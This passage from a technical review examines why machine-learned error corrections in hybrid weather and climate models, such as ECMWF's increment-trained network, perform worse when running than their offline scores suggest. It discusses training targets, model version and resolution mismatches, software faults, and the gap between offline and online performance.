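Zanna and colleagues may have seen this with their learned sea-ice correction. In a five-year simulation, it reduced errors in ice concentration around both poles. The depth of the ocean's well-mixed surface layer improved in the Greenland and Labrador Seas and in much of the Southern Ocean, but in the Weddell and Norwegian Seas, where the layer was already too deep, it deepened further. They suggest the correction may be exposing ice and ocean errors that used to compensate for each other. They did not test this, which would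 require a run with both components corrected.

One response is to retune the host model around the new component. *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model Through Equation Discovery* (2025) describes adding a formula for cloud cover, derived from high-resolution data, to the global climate model ICON. The developers then retuned the model automatically with the formula in place. Together, the formula and the retuning reduced long-standing errors in cloud cover over regions of low marine cloud by 24.1 to 75.8 per cent.

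In *Improving dynamical climate predictions with machine learning*, He, Brajard and colleagues (2025) corrected the atmosphere and ocean of a coupled model, separately and together. The simulated truth was a simplified atmosphere and ocean with 56 variables. The model they corrected had 36, because it lacked the finer atmospheric patterns, but its ocean was identical to the true one. They trained a network on about 125 years of analysis increments and made 30 forecasts of 60 years each.

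| Corrected component | Ocean currents | Ocean temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean only | No gain, and worse than the uncorrected host at long range | Better |
| Atmosphere only | Better for about 20 years, then similar to the uncorrected host | No gain |
| Both | Better than the uncorrected host after about 30 years | Best at all ranges |

Correcting the ocean alone did not improve results for the atmosphere. In the first 20 days, correcting the atmosphere alone did slightly better than correcting both.

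The ocean-only result shows that correcting one component can damage a forecast, but it is weak evidence that faults in the two components had been cancelling each other. In the public review of *Improving dynamical climate predictions with machine learning* (2025), the referee Alban Farchi, who led the ECMWF studies, objected that the ocean component has no error of its own by construction, so all its errors come from the atmosphere that drives it. The ocean-only network was therefore adding terms to a perfect ocean to offset a fault in the atmosphere, and the authors accepted that the set-up was not ideal for the question. A cleaner test would give both components a known fault, tune the host model so that the two cancel, and then correct one.

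### Correcting a finished forecast or the running model

If the feedback loop causes the poor performance, a correction applied outside the loop should avoid it. A network that adjusts a forecast after the host model has finished running cannot affect that model, so the network's inputs do not depend on its corrections. *Correcting errors in seasonal Arctic sea ice prediction of Earth system models* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares corrections inside and outside the loop in the Norwegian Climate Prediction Model.

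To correct the forecasts during the run, the authors paused the model on the 15th of each month, used a small network to estimate the errors in ice concentration, sea surface temperature and salinity, and resumed the model from the corrected state. To correct them afterwards, they used a network of the same design to adjust the monthly average ice concentration of the uncorrected forecasts. They call the two approaches online and offline, but they trained both networks on stored data without running the host model. They tested both approaches on forecasts for 2003 to 2021, which started four times a year and ran up to 11 months ahead.

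Both arrangements helped, but correcting the finished forecast helped more. It cut the error in total September Arctic ice extent by 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for correcting during the run. In forecasts started in July, correcting during the run made predictions of August ice extent in the Alaskan and Canadian regions less accurate than they were with no correction, significantly so in the Canadian one. It left too little ice there, and the researchers could not explain why.

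They attribute the overall difference to the rest of the model undoing part of the correction. The network corrects the ice on the 15th but does not correct the atmosphere, which keeps acting on the ice for the following month, so some of the error returns before the monthly average is complete.

Shifted inputs probably contribute too. The networks inside the run learned from forecasts started from a fresh analysis only a month earlier. In use, they received states that were up to 11 months into a forecast without new observations and had been altered by every earlier correction. The finished forecasts had a separate network for each starting month and each number of months ahead, so each network's inputs in use closely resembled its training inputs.

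The comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the two networks also predict different things. The network that corrects finished forecasts learned the error in the monthly average, which is what the evaluation measures, while the other learned the error at a single moment. The reference for both was a reanalysis that was made with the same model and keeps much of that model's bias.

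Applying the correction during the run also has a benefit that the ice scores don't measure. The improved ice affects the model's ice thickness, drift and ocean surface, which stay physically consistent with one another, whereas adjusting the finished forecast changes only the ice concentration. More frequent corrections might narrow the gap, but this could not be tested because the model's archive holds only one analysis increment per month.

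## What the correction is trained to predict

The second premise is that the developers trained the component to predict the quantity the host needs, which is the error the host is about to make in each step. ECMWF's network instead learned the increment for a whole window, which the hybrid model splits evenly among the steps. Whether the premise holds depends on how well this even split matches the error in each step and on what an increment contains besides that error.

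### From a 12-hour error to a 20-minute one

Suppose the host takes 36 steps of 20 minutes in a window and adds the same error, b, at every step. If the errors simply add up, the host is wrong by 36b at the end, and dividing by 36 recovers b exactly. But the host also carries its earlier errors forward and may amplify them. If every existing error grows by 2 per cent a step, the error from the last step is still b when the window ends, the one before it has become 1.02b, and the first has doubled. The total is

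b × (1 + 1.02 + 1.02² + … + 1.02³⁵) = 52b

If the forecast started from the true state and the analysis finds the whole error, a network with a perfect offline score returns −52b, and the hybrid model adds −52b/36, or −1.44b, at each step. The host's own error is b per step, so the net error is −0.44b, or 44 per cent of the original with the opposite sign. A host that ran too warm now runs too cold. If existing errors instead shrink by 2 per cent a step, the total is 25.8b and the correction removes 0.72b per step, which leaves 28 per cent of the error.

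Growth of 2 per cent a step is fast. If errors doubled every two days instead of every 12 hours, the overshoot would be only 9 per cent. A uniform overshoot would also be easy to fix, because developers could try a few divisors in the running model and settle on 52.

No single divisor suits every error, because some errors grow while others decay, yet the hybrid model divides all 412 outputs of ECMWF's network by the same number. Errors also move with the wind. At 10 metres per second, air travels 432 km in 12 hours, so an error that the host makes above a mountain range appears in the increments downstream. A network that takes one column of air at a time as input will learn to correct the wrong column. An error can also be missing from the target. If the host pushes an oscillation with a 12-hour period by the same amount at every step, the effects cancel over the cycle, and the increment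 is zero although every step was wrong.

A shorter window would give errors less time to grow or move, but would make them harder to distinguish from noise. Suppose the host's error is 0.03 °C per step and each analysis has a random error of 0.5 °C. The difference between two analyses then has noise of about 0.7 °C. Over 36 steps, the host's error adds up to about 1.1 °C, which is larger than the noise. Over one step it is 0.03 °C, and a developer would have to average about 550 cases just to reduce the noise to that size. This is why Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Online model error correction with neural networks in the incremental 4D-Var framework* that they would not train on an analysis for every step even if they had one.

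The windows also limit what the network can learn about the time of day. ECMWF's windows start at 09:00 and 21:00 UTC, so the training inputs come only from those two times. As Farchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024, the training data therefore don't show how the host's error develops in between. A hybrid model that recomputes the correction every three hours, as in the 2025 forecasts, uses the network at times of day for which it had no training examples.

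### What the assimilation adds to the target

A real analysis removes only part of the host's error, and the next forecast inherits the rest. Bach works out what this does to the increments, using a Kalman filter, a standard assimilation method for linear systems, whose weight K has settled to a constant. In one variable, suppose that the host adds an error B during each window and multiplies any error already present by m. The error of the short forecast then settles at

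E = B / (1 − m(1 − K))

and the average increment is −K × E. With K = 0.8 and errors that neither grow nor shrink (m = 1), E is 1.25B. The analysis catches four-fifths of that, which is exactly B. Each analysis misses a fifth of the error, but the errors left over from earlier windows make up the shortfall.

When errors grow, the two effects no longer cancel. In the 36-step example, B is 52b and m is 2.04, so the average increment has magnitude 70b and the per-step correction is 1.95b, almost twice what the host needs. When errors shrink by 2 per cent a step, the correction is 0.64b, compared with 0.72b if the analyses were perfect. Imperfect analyses therefore worsen the distortion whether errors grow or shrink.

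An increment also mixes the errors of several windows, which is a problem when those errors change with the weather. With K = 0.8 and m = 1, the latest window contributes 80 per cent of the increment's error signal, the one before it 16 per cent, and earlier ones the rest. Where observations are sparse and K is 0.3, the latest window contributes only 30 per cent. The network receives a single state, so in that case most of its target comes from windows that began in other states. This does little harm if the host's error varies slowly, over many windows, but it blurs an error that comes and goes with passing fronts.

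Bach shows that the average increment misses any host error in combinations of variables that the observations cannot distinguish, and that in a linear system part of this error cannot be recovered from the observations alone by any method. Increments can also contain more than model error, because in a nonlinear system even a perfect host may need adjustments in the same direction whenever the forecast looks a certain way. A network trained on increments learns these adjustments too. These results are exact for linear systems, and Bach's tests on a small nonlinear model support the main conclusions. The proportions of model error and other adjustments in the increments also depend on the assimilation method, which ECMWF changed in 2020.

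### The next window's increment or the current one

ECMWF's developers had to decide which increment the network should predict from a given state. The network that Farchi and colleagues tested in 2024 worked in what they call prediction mode, with the current analysis as input and the next window's increment as target. They trained a counterpart in post-processing mode, where the input is the short forecast that reaches the start of a window and the target is the increment at that same time.

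The two networks scored almost the same offline. The post-processing network's relative squared error was 0.760 for temperature, 0.749 for surface pressure and 0.906 for divergence, each within 0.013 of the prediction network's. Inside the weather model, the prediction network cut the error of the 500 hPa height by 1 to 2 per cent, but the post-processing network increased it. The post-processing network also made wind forecasts worse at all levels, inside and outside the tropics.

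The reason is the timing of the error. The increment at 21:00 corrects a forecast that began at 09:00, so it measures the host's error during the day. Prediction mode pairs that increment with the 09:00 state, before the error developed, while post-processing mode pairs it with the 21:00 state, after it developed.

At some location, the host might gain 1 °C too much between 09:00 and 21:00 and lose 1 °C too much overnight. At 09:00, the prediction network returns −1 °C, the hybrid model spreads this over the day, and the daytime error disappears. At 21:00, the post-processing network also returns −1 °C, because that is the correct adjustment to the forecast that has just finished. The hybrid model spreads this over the night, when the host is already cooling too much. This doubles the night-time error, even though both networks can have perfect offline scores.

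The post-processing network's target is suited to adjusting a 12-hour forecast after it has ended, rather than correcting the host model as it runs. A correction applied half a day late would still help with an error that persists for days. This may be why both networks improved temperatures above the 100 hPa level, where the host model's errors change slowly.

The two networks also differ in their inputs, since a forecast contains the host's latest error and an analysis has had most of it removed. This difference seems to matter less, because Farchi and colleagues found similar results with either input in their 2022 study, where they kept the target at the next window's increment. The ECMWF comparison covers only one summer and one pair of networks, but the developers had predicted the outcome from the timing argument before they ran the comparison.

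### A network trained on the true error

An obvious remedy for a bad stand-in is to train on the truth. This is impossible for the atmosphere, but Farchi and colleagues could do it in 2022 because their truth was a simulation. They used a quasi-geostrophic model, a simplified description of large-scale flow outside the tropics, with two layers and 1,600 variables. The true system had layers 6,000 and 4,000 metres deep and took 10-minute steps, while the host model had layers of 5,750 and 4,250 metres and took 20-minute steps.

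They simulated noisy observations at 30 places every two hours and assimilated them in one-day windows. They then trained a small network of 386 parameters on the increments, and a second network of the same design on the host's true one-day error. They divided both targets by 72, the number of host steps in a day. The offline score is the relative squared error against the true one-day error.

| Correction | Offline score | RMSE, first day (analysis) | RMSE, second day |
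|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.157 | 0.350 |
| Trained on increments | 0.735 | 0.144 | 0.265 |
| Trained on the true error | 0.334 | 0.133 | 0.263 |

Offline, the network trained on the true errors removed two-thirds of the squared error, while the one trained on increments removed only about a quarter. On the second day of the forecast, the two performed almost equally. Increments were smaller on average than the true errors, so the network trained on increments corrected too weakly, but this did little harm once the host was running.

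In a further experiment, the authors continued training the increment-trained network online, updating it after each of 257 daily windows. By the end, its second-day and eighth-day forecasts were more accurate than those of the network trained offline on the truth. This looks paradoxical, because a network fitted to the host's error should predict that error best.

The paper attributes the poor live performance to two assumptions about how the hybrid model uses the network's output. One is that the error grows linearly over the day, which justifies dividing it by 72. The other is that the correction stays constant for the whole window, which the simplified method requires. The second network was trained on the exact error over a day, but the host needed the error over 20 minutes. Online training fits the parameters to the resulting forecasts, so it can compensate for both assumptions without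 needing the correct per-step error as a target.

The experiment does not show how much each assumption matters. Training on the true error of a single 20-minute step would remove only the first assumption. The authors mention this option but do not report trying it. They found that the hybrid model forecast the second day better when it kept the first day's correction than when it recomputed the correction from the forecast state. They attribute this to the analysis, which had been computed with a constant correction and so suited a model that kept the correction constant.

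The network's small size may also contribute. It could not represent the true error fully, and online training may have used its few parameters for the errors that matter most for a forecast. Size did affect the long-range results. The correction trained on the truth began to degrade the forecast rapidly after about 10 days and the one trained on increments after about 15, apparently because a weak correction does less harm once the forecast has left the true path. With larger networks, the correction trained on the truth was better than the one trained on increments throughout the forecast. The network trained online lost its advantage after day 10 and got worse faster than the others.

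### Why squared-error training smooths the corrections

Similar inputs can be followed by different increments. Suppose the input shows that the host has missed a sharp 2 °C feature, which is equally likely to be at point A or point B. Predicting 2 °C at A gives a squared error of either 0 or 8, which averages 4. Predicting no correction always gives 4, and predicting 1 °C at both points always gives 2. Squared-error training therefore favours a weak, spread-out correction that matches neither case. In general, as Bach notes, it drives a flexible network with plenty of data towards the average of all the increments that occurred with a given input.

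This average varies less than the increments themselves. For an ideal predictor of this kind, the variance of the predictions equals the variance of the targets times the share of it that the predictor explains. ECMWF's network explained about a quarter of the variance in the temperature increments, so the variance of its predictions should be about 4 times too low. For divergence, with 8 per cent explained, the factor would be 12. Farchi and colleagues measured factors from 1.5 to 10. The match is rough, but it suggests that much of the smoothing comes from training the network as intended on a target that is hard to predict. Their other diagnostics fit this reading. The network got the global average nearly right, and its predicted patterns correlated with the real ones better than the researchers expected from its scores. Its main error was too little amplitude, especially at smaller scales.

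A correction that is right on average can still be wrong for a host that responds to individual values. In the example of points A and B, suppose the host starts a thunderstorm wherever the correction warms the air by at least 1.5 °C. The true correction would always start one storm, at either A or B. The smoothed correction warms both points by only 1 °C, so it never starts a storm.

A network could instead pick one of the plausible patterns at random, which would restore the variance but score poorly offline. The expected squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice its variance, so an ideal random draw has twice the squared error of the ideal average. If the average has a relative squared error of 0.754 for temperature, the random draw has 1.51, which is worse than no correction. A developer who selects networks by squared error will always reject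 the random draw, regardless of its effect on the running model.

Nobody has measured how much of ECMWF's gap comes from smoothing. The weak corrections in the 2022 experiment show that low amplitude also has a benefit, because it limits the damage when the network is wrong.

### Nudging tendencies

Nudging is another way to estimate the host's error. The developers run the host over a past period and, at every step, pull its state weakly towards a reference such as a reanalysis. The pull is the difference between the reference and the state, divided by a chosen timescale. If the host gains 0.1 °C too much per hour and the timescale is six hours, the state warms until it is 0.6 °C above the reference, where the pull of −0.1 °C per hour exactly offsets the error. Nudging therefore gives the error as a rate while the host is running, without dividing an accumulated error by a number of steps.

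It still does not always give the per-step error, because the host also amplifies or damps the deviation that builds up before the pull balances it. The table applies this to the 36-step example and shows the correction each target would produce when the host needs a correction of size b.

| Target | Errors grow 2% a step | Errors stay constant | Errors shrink 2% a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increment over 36 steps, each window starting from the truth | 1.44b | b | 0.72b |
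| Increment over 36 steps, each analysis removing 80% of the error | 1.95b | b | 0.64b |
| Nudging with a 6-hour timescale | 1.56b | b | 0.74b |
| Nudging with a 1-hour timescale | 1.06b | b | 0.94b |

With a six-hour timescale, nudging is about as distorted as the increment that starts from the truth. A one-hour timescale nearly removes the distortion, but the strong pull also makes the host follow the reference's errors, including any from interpolating between its stored times.

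In *Retrofitting Earth System Models with Cadence-Limited Neural Operator Updates*, Bora, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the six-hour timescale to nudge the atmosphere of E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model, towards ECMWF's reanalysis for 2009 and 2010. They averaged the nudging over three hours to suppress noise, and trained networks to predict that average from the state at the start of the three hours. The hybrid model applied the correction only at the first half-hour step of each three-hour window. In short trials, correcting at every step had required more computation and disrupted the model's dynamics and physics. The authors attributed the disruption to training the networks without the host model's response.

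All the hybrid runs completed the five test years, 2012 to 2016. The two best network designs reduced RMSE by 2 to 10 per cent for most quantities and seasons compared with the uncorrected model, while two simpler designs made temperature and humidity substantially less accurate. The authors used weak, intermittent corrections for stability and acknowledge that these limit how much error the method can remove.

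An earlier study, *Correcting weather and climate models by machine learning nudged historical simulations*, did apply its correction at every step. It trained a random forest, a method that averages the outputs of many decision trees, on nudges to a coarse version of the US weather model FV3GFS. The year-long runs showed no sign of instability, and the error in annual rainfall fell by about 20 per cent. A random forest's output, unlike a neural network's, cannot leave the range of the training data because it is an average of stored targets, and this probably helped keep the runs stable. Sanford and colleagues also trained their wind-correcting network on nudges, and it crashed, so a better target evidently does not prevent the feedback that leads a run into unfamiliar states.

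### Filtered simulations and raw observations

Turbulence researchers can compute the training target for a learned closure from a simulation fine enough to resolve the small eddies. They smooth its velocity field onto the coarse grid and calculate the stress, which is the effect of the lost eddies on the smoothed flow. For example, if a coarse cell covers two fine cells with velocities of 1 and 3 metres per second, the smoothed velocity is 2 and its square is 4, but the average of the squares is 5. The difference of 1 is the stress that the closure has to predict in that cell.

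This target is exact for the smoothed equations, but the host solves them on a grid, which introduces numerical errors that the stress does not include. For example, when a steady wind carries a smoke pattern along, smoothing creates no extra term, so the exact stress is zero. A common scheme that estimates slopes from the two neighbouring cells would still move a wave four cells long at only 64 per cent of its true speed, and a stress of zero would not correct this error. The network of Brenowitz and colleagues that crashed its host after six days had the same general type of target, with heating and moistening in place of stress, although the main cause of the crash appears to have been the feedback through upper-air humidity.

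Raw observations avoid both the averaging and the assimilation, but an instrument measures one place at one time, so the host has to run to that moment before its output can be compared with the measurement. At ECMWF, online training cut temperature errors above 100 hPa by up to 30 per cent in the northern hemisphere. Farchi and colleagues believe that a significant part of the gain from online training came from fitting observations directly, but they did not test this separately from the effect of having the host in the training loop.

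## When the live system differs from the one that produced the training data

A network trained on exactly the right quantity still learns it for one particular host model. The third premise is that the live system contains that same host. Developers can break this premise by upgrading the host, running it at another resolution, changing the data assimilation used to produce the training targets, or connecting the network to the host with faulty software. ECMWF's 2024 study changed the version, resolution and assimilation method together, so its forecast scores cannot show how much each change mattered.

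### A new model version

An upgrade that reduces a host's faults can make a good correction harmful. Suppose the old host warms a layer of air by 0.03 °C too much per step and the network returns −0.03 °C. If an upgrade cuts the fault to 0.01 °C, the hybrid cools the layer by 0.02 °C too much per step, which is twice the error of the upgraded host alone. The old correction helps only while the remaining fault is more than half the size of the correction. A weak correction is therefore more likely to still help after an upgrade. A correction of −0.01 °C would do harm only if the fault fell below 0.005 °C, so the low amplitude that comes from squared-error training gives some protection.

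Farchi and colleagues trained their network on data from cycles 43r1 to 47r2 and ran it in cycle 48r1. They expected the host's errors to be roughly similar throughout the archive, because no major model update occurred during that period. To check how much the age of the data matters, they trained the same network on fewer and fewer days, using either the oldest days, the most recent, or an even spread across the archive. They scored every version on the same held-out data from the last cycles in the archive.

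More data generally helped, and recent data beat older data in almost all cases. The best result came from the most recent 1,024 of the 1,370 available days. Adding the other 346 days, nearly all of 2017, did not improve the network further. The paper explains this as a trade-off, since a large network needs many examples but older examples describe faults that later updates have changed. According to the paper, the best number of days probably depends on the size of the network.

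The test does not isolate the effect of the model version. ECMWF changed its assimilation method in June 2020, so the last four months of the training period used the same method as the test data, while the earlier years did not. A small set of recent days therefore matched the test data in both model version and assimilation method. Small sets of consecutive days also cover only part of the year, whereas the test covers all seasons. These problems affect the comparison between 1,024 and 1,370 days less, and there the benefit of dropping old data was so small that the paper reports only an apparent optimum. The whole test was run offline, so it doesn't show how much outdated data degraded the live forecasts.

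### A different resolution

On held-out data containing only wavelengths of at least 2,700 km, the network's relative squared error for temperature was 0.754. When Farchi and colleagues tested the same network on fields with wavelengths down to about 640 km, the error rose to 0.877. Part of this rise is unavoidable because the finer fields contain small patterns absent from the network's training data, and its errors on them count in full.

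Another part comes from the network itself. Versions of it were trained on coarser and finer data, with either all four variables or temperature alone, and all were tested on the 640 km fields. The table gives the relative squared error for temperature.

| Shortest wavelength in the training data | Trained on four variables | Trained on temperature alone |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,700 km | 0.982 | 0.855 |
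| About 2,700 km | 0.877 | 0.842 |
| About 1,300 km | 0.837 | 0.843 |

The temperature-only network scored about the same whatever its training resolution. The four-variable network had more information, yet it did worse unless it was trained at a fairly fine resolution. The paper concludes that it relied on relations between variables that hold only at the training resolution.

Vorticity and divergence vary strongly over short distances, and smoothing removes most of that variation. Suppose that in the smoothed data, a divergence of 1 unit goes with a temperature increment of −0.1 °C, and the network learns this relation. In finer fields, a cluster of storms produces a local divergence of 5 units, and the network responds with −0.5 °C, although the host may have no such error there. A network that receives only temperature can't make this mistake. If relations that fail in finer fields had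 done no harm, the four-variable network should have scored at least as well as the temperature-only one, so they probably account for 0.035 or more of the 0.123 rise.

Training on finer data reduced the problem for temperature. When Farchi and colleagues tested a later version on wavelengths down to about 315 km, its temperature score (lower is better) fell from 0.835 after training on the 2,700 km data to 0.757 with 1,300 km data and 0.740 with 640 km data. Still finer training data brought no further gain. Vorticity and divergence stayed almost unpredictable at every training resolution, with scores above 0.99.

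The resolution of the host matters as well as that of the network's data. The archive came from ECMWF's operational system, which ran on a finer grid than the forecasts in the online test. According to Farchi and colleagues, the operational analysis now resolves wavelengths down to about 30 km, compared with about 100 km in the research forecasts. A coarser host leaves more of the weather to its parameterizations and makes different errors, so even without the change of cycle, the network would have been trained on one configuration's errors and used to correct another's.

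### A different assimilation method

Until June 2020, ECMWF's assimilation treated the host as perfect within each 12-hour window (a strong constraint) and attributed every mismatch with the observations to the starting state. Its replacement, weak-constraint 4D-Var, estimates an error that the host makes at a constant rate during the window and corrects for it as the host runs. This moved part of the host's stratospheric error out of the increments.

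Suppose the host warms the air at 50 hPa by 0.6 °C too much in each window. Under the old method, the increment is −0.6 °C. If the new method assigns 0.48 °C to the error term, the increment shrinks to −0.12 °C, even though the host's error hasn't changed. A network trained on the old increments still outputs −0.6 °C, which misses the new target by 0.48 °C. Making no correction would miss it by only 0.12 °C, so the network's squared error is 16 times as large.

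Farchi and colleagues at first expected the mixture of methods to have little effect, but it probably explains why the network increased temperature errors between 100 and 10 hPa in the offline test. In the live test, they ran the hybrid with the old strong-constraint method, so the network replaced the error term. In the toy case, the host then needs the full −0.6 °C correction, which the network with the very poor offline score supplies. Running the network and the error term together would cool the air by 1.08 °C, leaving it 0.48 °C too cold.

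ECMWF's developers later discarded the data from before 2021 and changed the training target to the sum of the increment and the error that the weak-constraint method had diagnosed over the window. One such network predicted most accurately near the surface and in the stratosphere, the region where the 2024 network had scored worst. Most of its temperature score of 0.619 came from recurring errors, since the climatological increment already scored 0.659.

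A centre can change the target without replacing its method. Suppose a new satellite raises K, the weight on the observations, from 0.8 to 0.9. In the example where errors grow by 2 per cent a step, Bach's formula then gives an average increment of 59 times the host's per-step error, down from 70, so the target shrinks by 16 per cent although the host is unchanged.

Bach also shows that a systematic error in the observations acts like an additional model error. Suppose a thermometer reads 1 °C too low, K is 0.8 and errors halve from one window to the next. Even with a perfect host model, the increments then average −0.44 °C. They return to zero once the station replaces the instrument, but a network trained on the earlier increments would keep cooling the air.

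### A training set from a single model cycle

The 2026 study removed most of these mismatches at once. Farchi and colleagues ran a reanalysis covering April 2017 to March 2022 with the same cycle and grid as their later forecasts, and they used the strong-constraint method throughout. They trained on the first four years and validated on the fifth.

Two differences remained. The forecasts started from operational analyses, so the network's first input came from a finer grid and a different assimilation method. The observing system also changed during the five years, as it does in any reanalysis of real observations, and Bach's argument implies that this changes the increments too.

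The largest gain for the 500 hPa height was about 4 per cent, up from 1 to 2 per cent in 2024. Even if removing the mismatches produced all of that increase, the mismatches had reduced the earlier network's gain by only two or three percentage points, which is small compared with the 13 per cent that the offline temperature score implies. Version mismatch therefore looks like a minor cause of the gap, as the developers had judged.

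The two tests differed in more than version, so the comparison is not a controlled ablation. The 2026 test used an easier benchmark and more frequent updates, which probably raised its measured gain and would make the share due to version even smaller. Other differences may have lowered the 2026 gain relative to 2024. The 2024 test ran only in summer, a favourable season, and also applied the correction during assimilation, so its forecasts could start from better analyses.

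A cleaner test would train two networks of the same design, one on the operational archive and one on the single-cycle reanalysis, and run both in the same forecasts. ECMWF's developers have built both kinds of network but have not published a comparison of them. In April 2026, Farchi and colleagues presented forecasts for 2025 from a network trained on three years of operational increments, and the October study covers the same year using the network trained on the reanalysis.

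A climate study provides stronger evidence that a component can fail even in the host that produced its training data. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*) trained 90 networks to replace the small cloud simulations inside a climate model, then ran each network in that same model. The version and grid were unchanged, no assimilation was involved, and the training target was what the cloud simulations had actually returned to the host at each 20-minute step. Most of the hybrid models ran stably, but some drifted badly or crashed, in one case within ten simulated days. All designs also left the tropical air too dry. An upgrade, a change of grid or a poor stand-in for the host's error cannot explain these failures.

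### The software between network and host

Developers usually train networks in Python but have to run them inside a Fortran host. ECMWF's developers wrote their own Fortran library to run the network inside the forecasting system. To compute each correction, the hybrid converts the host's fields from wave amplitudes to grid values and rescales them with the averages and spreads of the training data. It then applies the network, reverses the rescaling, divides the result among the time steps and converts it back to wave amplitudes. An error in any of these steps, such as reading the vertical levels in reverse order, would not change the offline score, because the offline test uses different code.

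The library also restricts the choice of network. It supports fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives the output of every unit in the layer before. Farchi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the library could easily be extended to convolutional layers, but that designs with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, would require hand-written code. The design that scores best offline may therefore be difficult to install in the live system.

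Lin and colleagues lost runs to a software fault unrelated to the networks' predictions. To speed up their simulations about fourfold, they had switched to a different binding, the software that lets a Fortran model call a network. The new binding needed an explicit command to release the memory holding the network's inputs and outputs, and the team did not use it properly. In one set of 18 simulations, 10 ran out of memory, most of them in the middle of the fifth simulated year.

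The fault took so long to appear because each step leaked only a little memory. With 20-minute steps, a simulated year has 26,280 steps. If each step leaked 100 kilobytes, four and a half years would use up about 12 gigabytes. A test of one simulated month would have passed. The affected networks had more inputs than the others in the study, which may be why they ran out of memory first.

The paper judged this set over four years instead of five and says the cut probably did not change its conclusions much. A study that reported only the share of completed runs would have counted the ten as unstable hybrids. Newer versions of the binding release the memory automatically.

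### Training-serving skew

Companies that use machine learning to rank adverts or recommend products call the same problem training-serving skew. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) defines it as a difference between the input values, or features, that a model was trained on and those it receives in production. It can arise when the training table includes information that was not yet available at the time of prediction, or when separate programs compute the same feature for training and for live use. Even after both faults are fixed, the live values can lag behind the events they summarise.

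The delivery company DoorDash measured the effect on a model that predicts whether a customer will order from an advertised shop. *Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last Mile Delivery Marketplace* (2025) reports that the model's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen order higher than a randomly chosen non-order, was 4.3 per cent lower live than offline. The training data were three months old when the live experiment began, so customers' habits might have changed. The team had also computed many of the new features from the archive because they had no live records.

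To tell these explanations apart, the team scored the same new model on three datasets.

| Month of the data | Source of the features | AUC relative to the model in service |
|---|---|---|
| June | Rebuilt from the archive | +2.50% |
| September | Rebuilt from the archive | +2.45% |
| September | Recorded by the live system | −1.80% |

Moving from June to September made almost no difference, which rules out a change in customers' habits as the cause of the gap. Replacing the rebuilt features with the recorded ones, for the same month and model, lowered the AUC by 4.25 points, almost exactly the size of the gap. The model had appeared to improve on the one in service, but with the recorded features it performed worse.

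The team traced the difference to two faults in the live feature store. New values took one to two days to arrive, so a customer who ordered yesterday could still appear inactive. The daily upload also added and overwrote values but did not promptly delete old ones. For example, suppose a feature counts a customer's orders over the past week, and the upload lists only customers with at least one. When a customer stops ordering, they no longer appear in the upload, so the store keeps returning the old count.

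To reproduce the delay, the team rebuilt each training feature as it would have stood two, three or four days earlier, choosing the offset that best matched the live system. This did not fully solve the problem of undeleted values, so they also began recording the most affected features as the live system served them. In the latest version of the model, the gap was 0.76 per cent.

Unlike the weather studies, DoorDash's test was an ablation that changed one factor and held the others fixed. The company was able to do this because it could score the model on recorded inputs without rerunning the live system. With a hybrid weather model, researchers could use recorded inputs to see how the network responds to live states, but they would need a new run to see how the host model responds to the network.

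## Whether a better offline score means a better online result

The network with the lowest offline error may not make the best hybrid model, even if the live inputs resemble the archive, the target is the one the host needs, and nobody has changed the host. This is because choosing a network by offline error also relies on the fourth premise, that the score weights errors as the running system does, and that premise may be false.

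### Constant errors and random errors

A component with a better offline score can do worse in a live run when errors accumulate without damping. For example, two components might predict how much heat enters a perfectly insulated tank at each step. Component A makes a random error of typical size 1 at every step, as often positive as negative, while component B always makes the same error, 0.1. On stored data, the RMSE is 1 for A and 0.1 for B. In a run, A's errors mostly cancel, and their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps, to about √1000 ≈ 32 after 1,000 steps. B's errors all have the same sign and add up to 100, so B ends up about three times worse than A despite scoring ten times better offline.

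Which component does better depends on the length of the run. After n steps A's total is about √n and B's is 0.1n, so B's is smaller until about step 100, which is about two days if a step is half an hour. B is therefore better for one-day forecasts, and A is better for climate simulations.

The online ranking also depends on damping. If the host removes 10 per cent of the existing error at each step, the totals level off at about 2.3 for A and 1.0 for B, and the offline ranking is right again. If it removes only 1 per cent, they level off at about 7.1 and 10, and the offline ranking is wrong. The order switches at about 2 per cent per step. A hybrid model contains many quantities with different rates of damping, so no single offline weighting of errors suits all of them.

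Most components make both random and constant errors, and the constant part barely affects a squared-error score. A component with a random error of 1 and a constant error of 0.1 has an RMSE of √(1² + 0.1²) = 1.005, half a per cent worse than one with the random error alone, so a developer comparing them offline would call them tied. After 1,000 undamped steps, the typical error is about 105 for the first component and 32 for the second.

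Lin and colleagues' offline and online scores in *Navigating the Noise* differ in the same way. Offline, they square the error of every sample. Online, they first average the hybrid's temperature over each month and over eight longitudes, subtract the reference simulation's matching average, and then square the difference. Random errors largely cancel in those averages, so the online score mostly measures persistent errors, which have little effect on the offline score.

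### 2,970 networks in one climate model

Lin and colleagues initially hypothesized that offline error, online error and stability improve together. To test this, they trained 2,970 fully connected networks to replace the embedded cloud simulations in a simplified climate model of an ocean-covered planet with a fixed season. They compared nine configurations, a baseline and eight variants that each changed one design decision. Each configuration had 330 networks with randomly drawn settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate. They ran every network in the climate model for up to one simulated year.

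The table shows the baseline's results and how six of the variants changed them. The online error is the median over the runs that completed the year. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Configuration | Offline heating error (°C per day) | Runs that completed the year | Online temperature error (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.93 | 42.7% | 3.48 |
| No memory inputs | +0.567 | −32.7 points | +0.80 |
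| Specific instead of relative humidity as input | +0.029 | −26.1 points | +0.13* |
| No ozone input | +0.004* | +13.3 points | +0.21 |
| Absolute-error loss | −0.023 | +32.4 points | +1.16 |
| No dropout | −0.077 | −14.2 points | −0.97 |
| Training on three climates | −0.001* | +27.3 points | −0.24 |

Removing the memory inputs, which are the heating and moistening rates from the previous step, made all three measures worse, as the hypothesis predicts. Two other variants contradict it. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not depend on a few of them. Removing it lowered both offline and online error, but the share of runs that survived fell by 14 points. An absolute-error loss, which counts each error in proportion to its size instead of its square, also lowered offline error and raised survival by 32 points, but it increased online error by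 a third.

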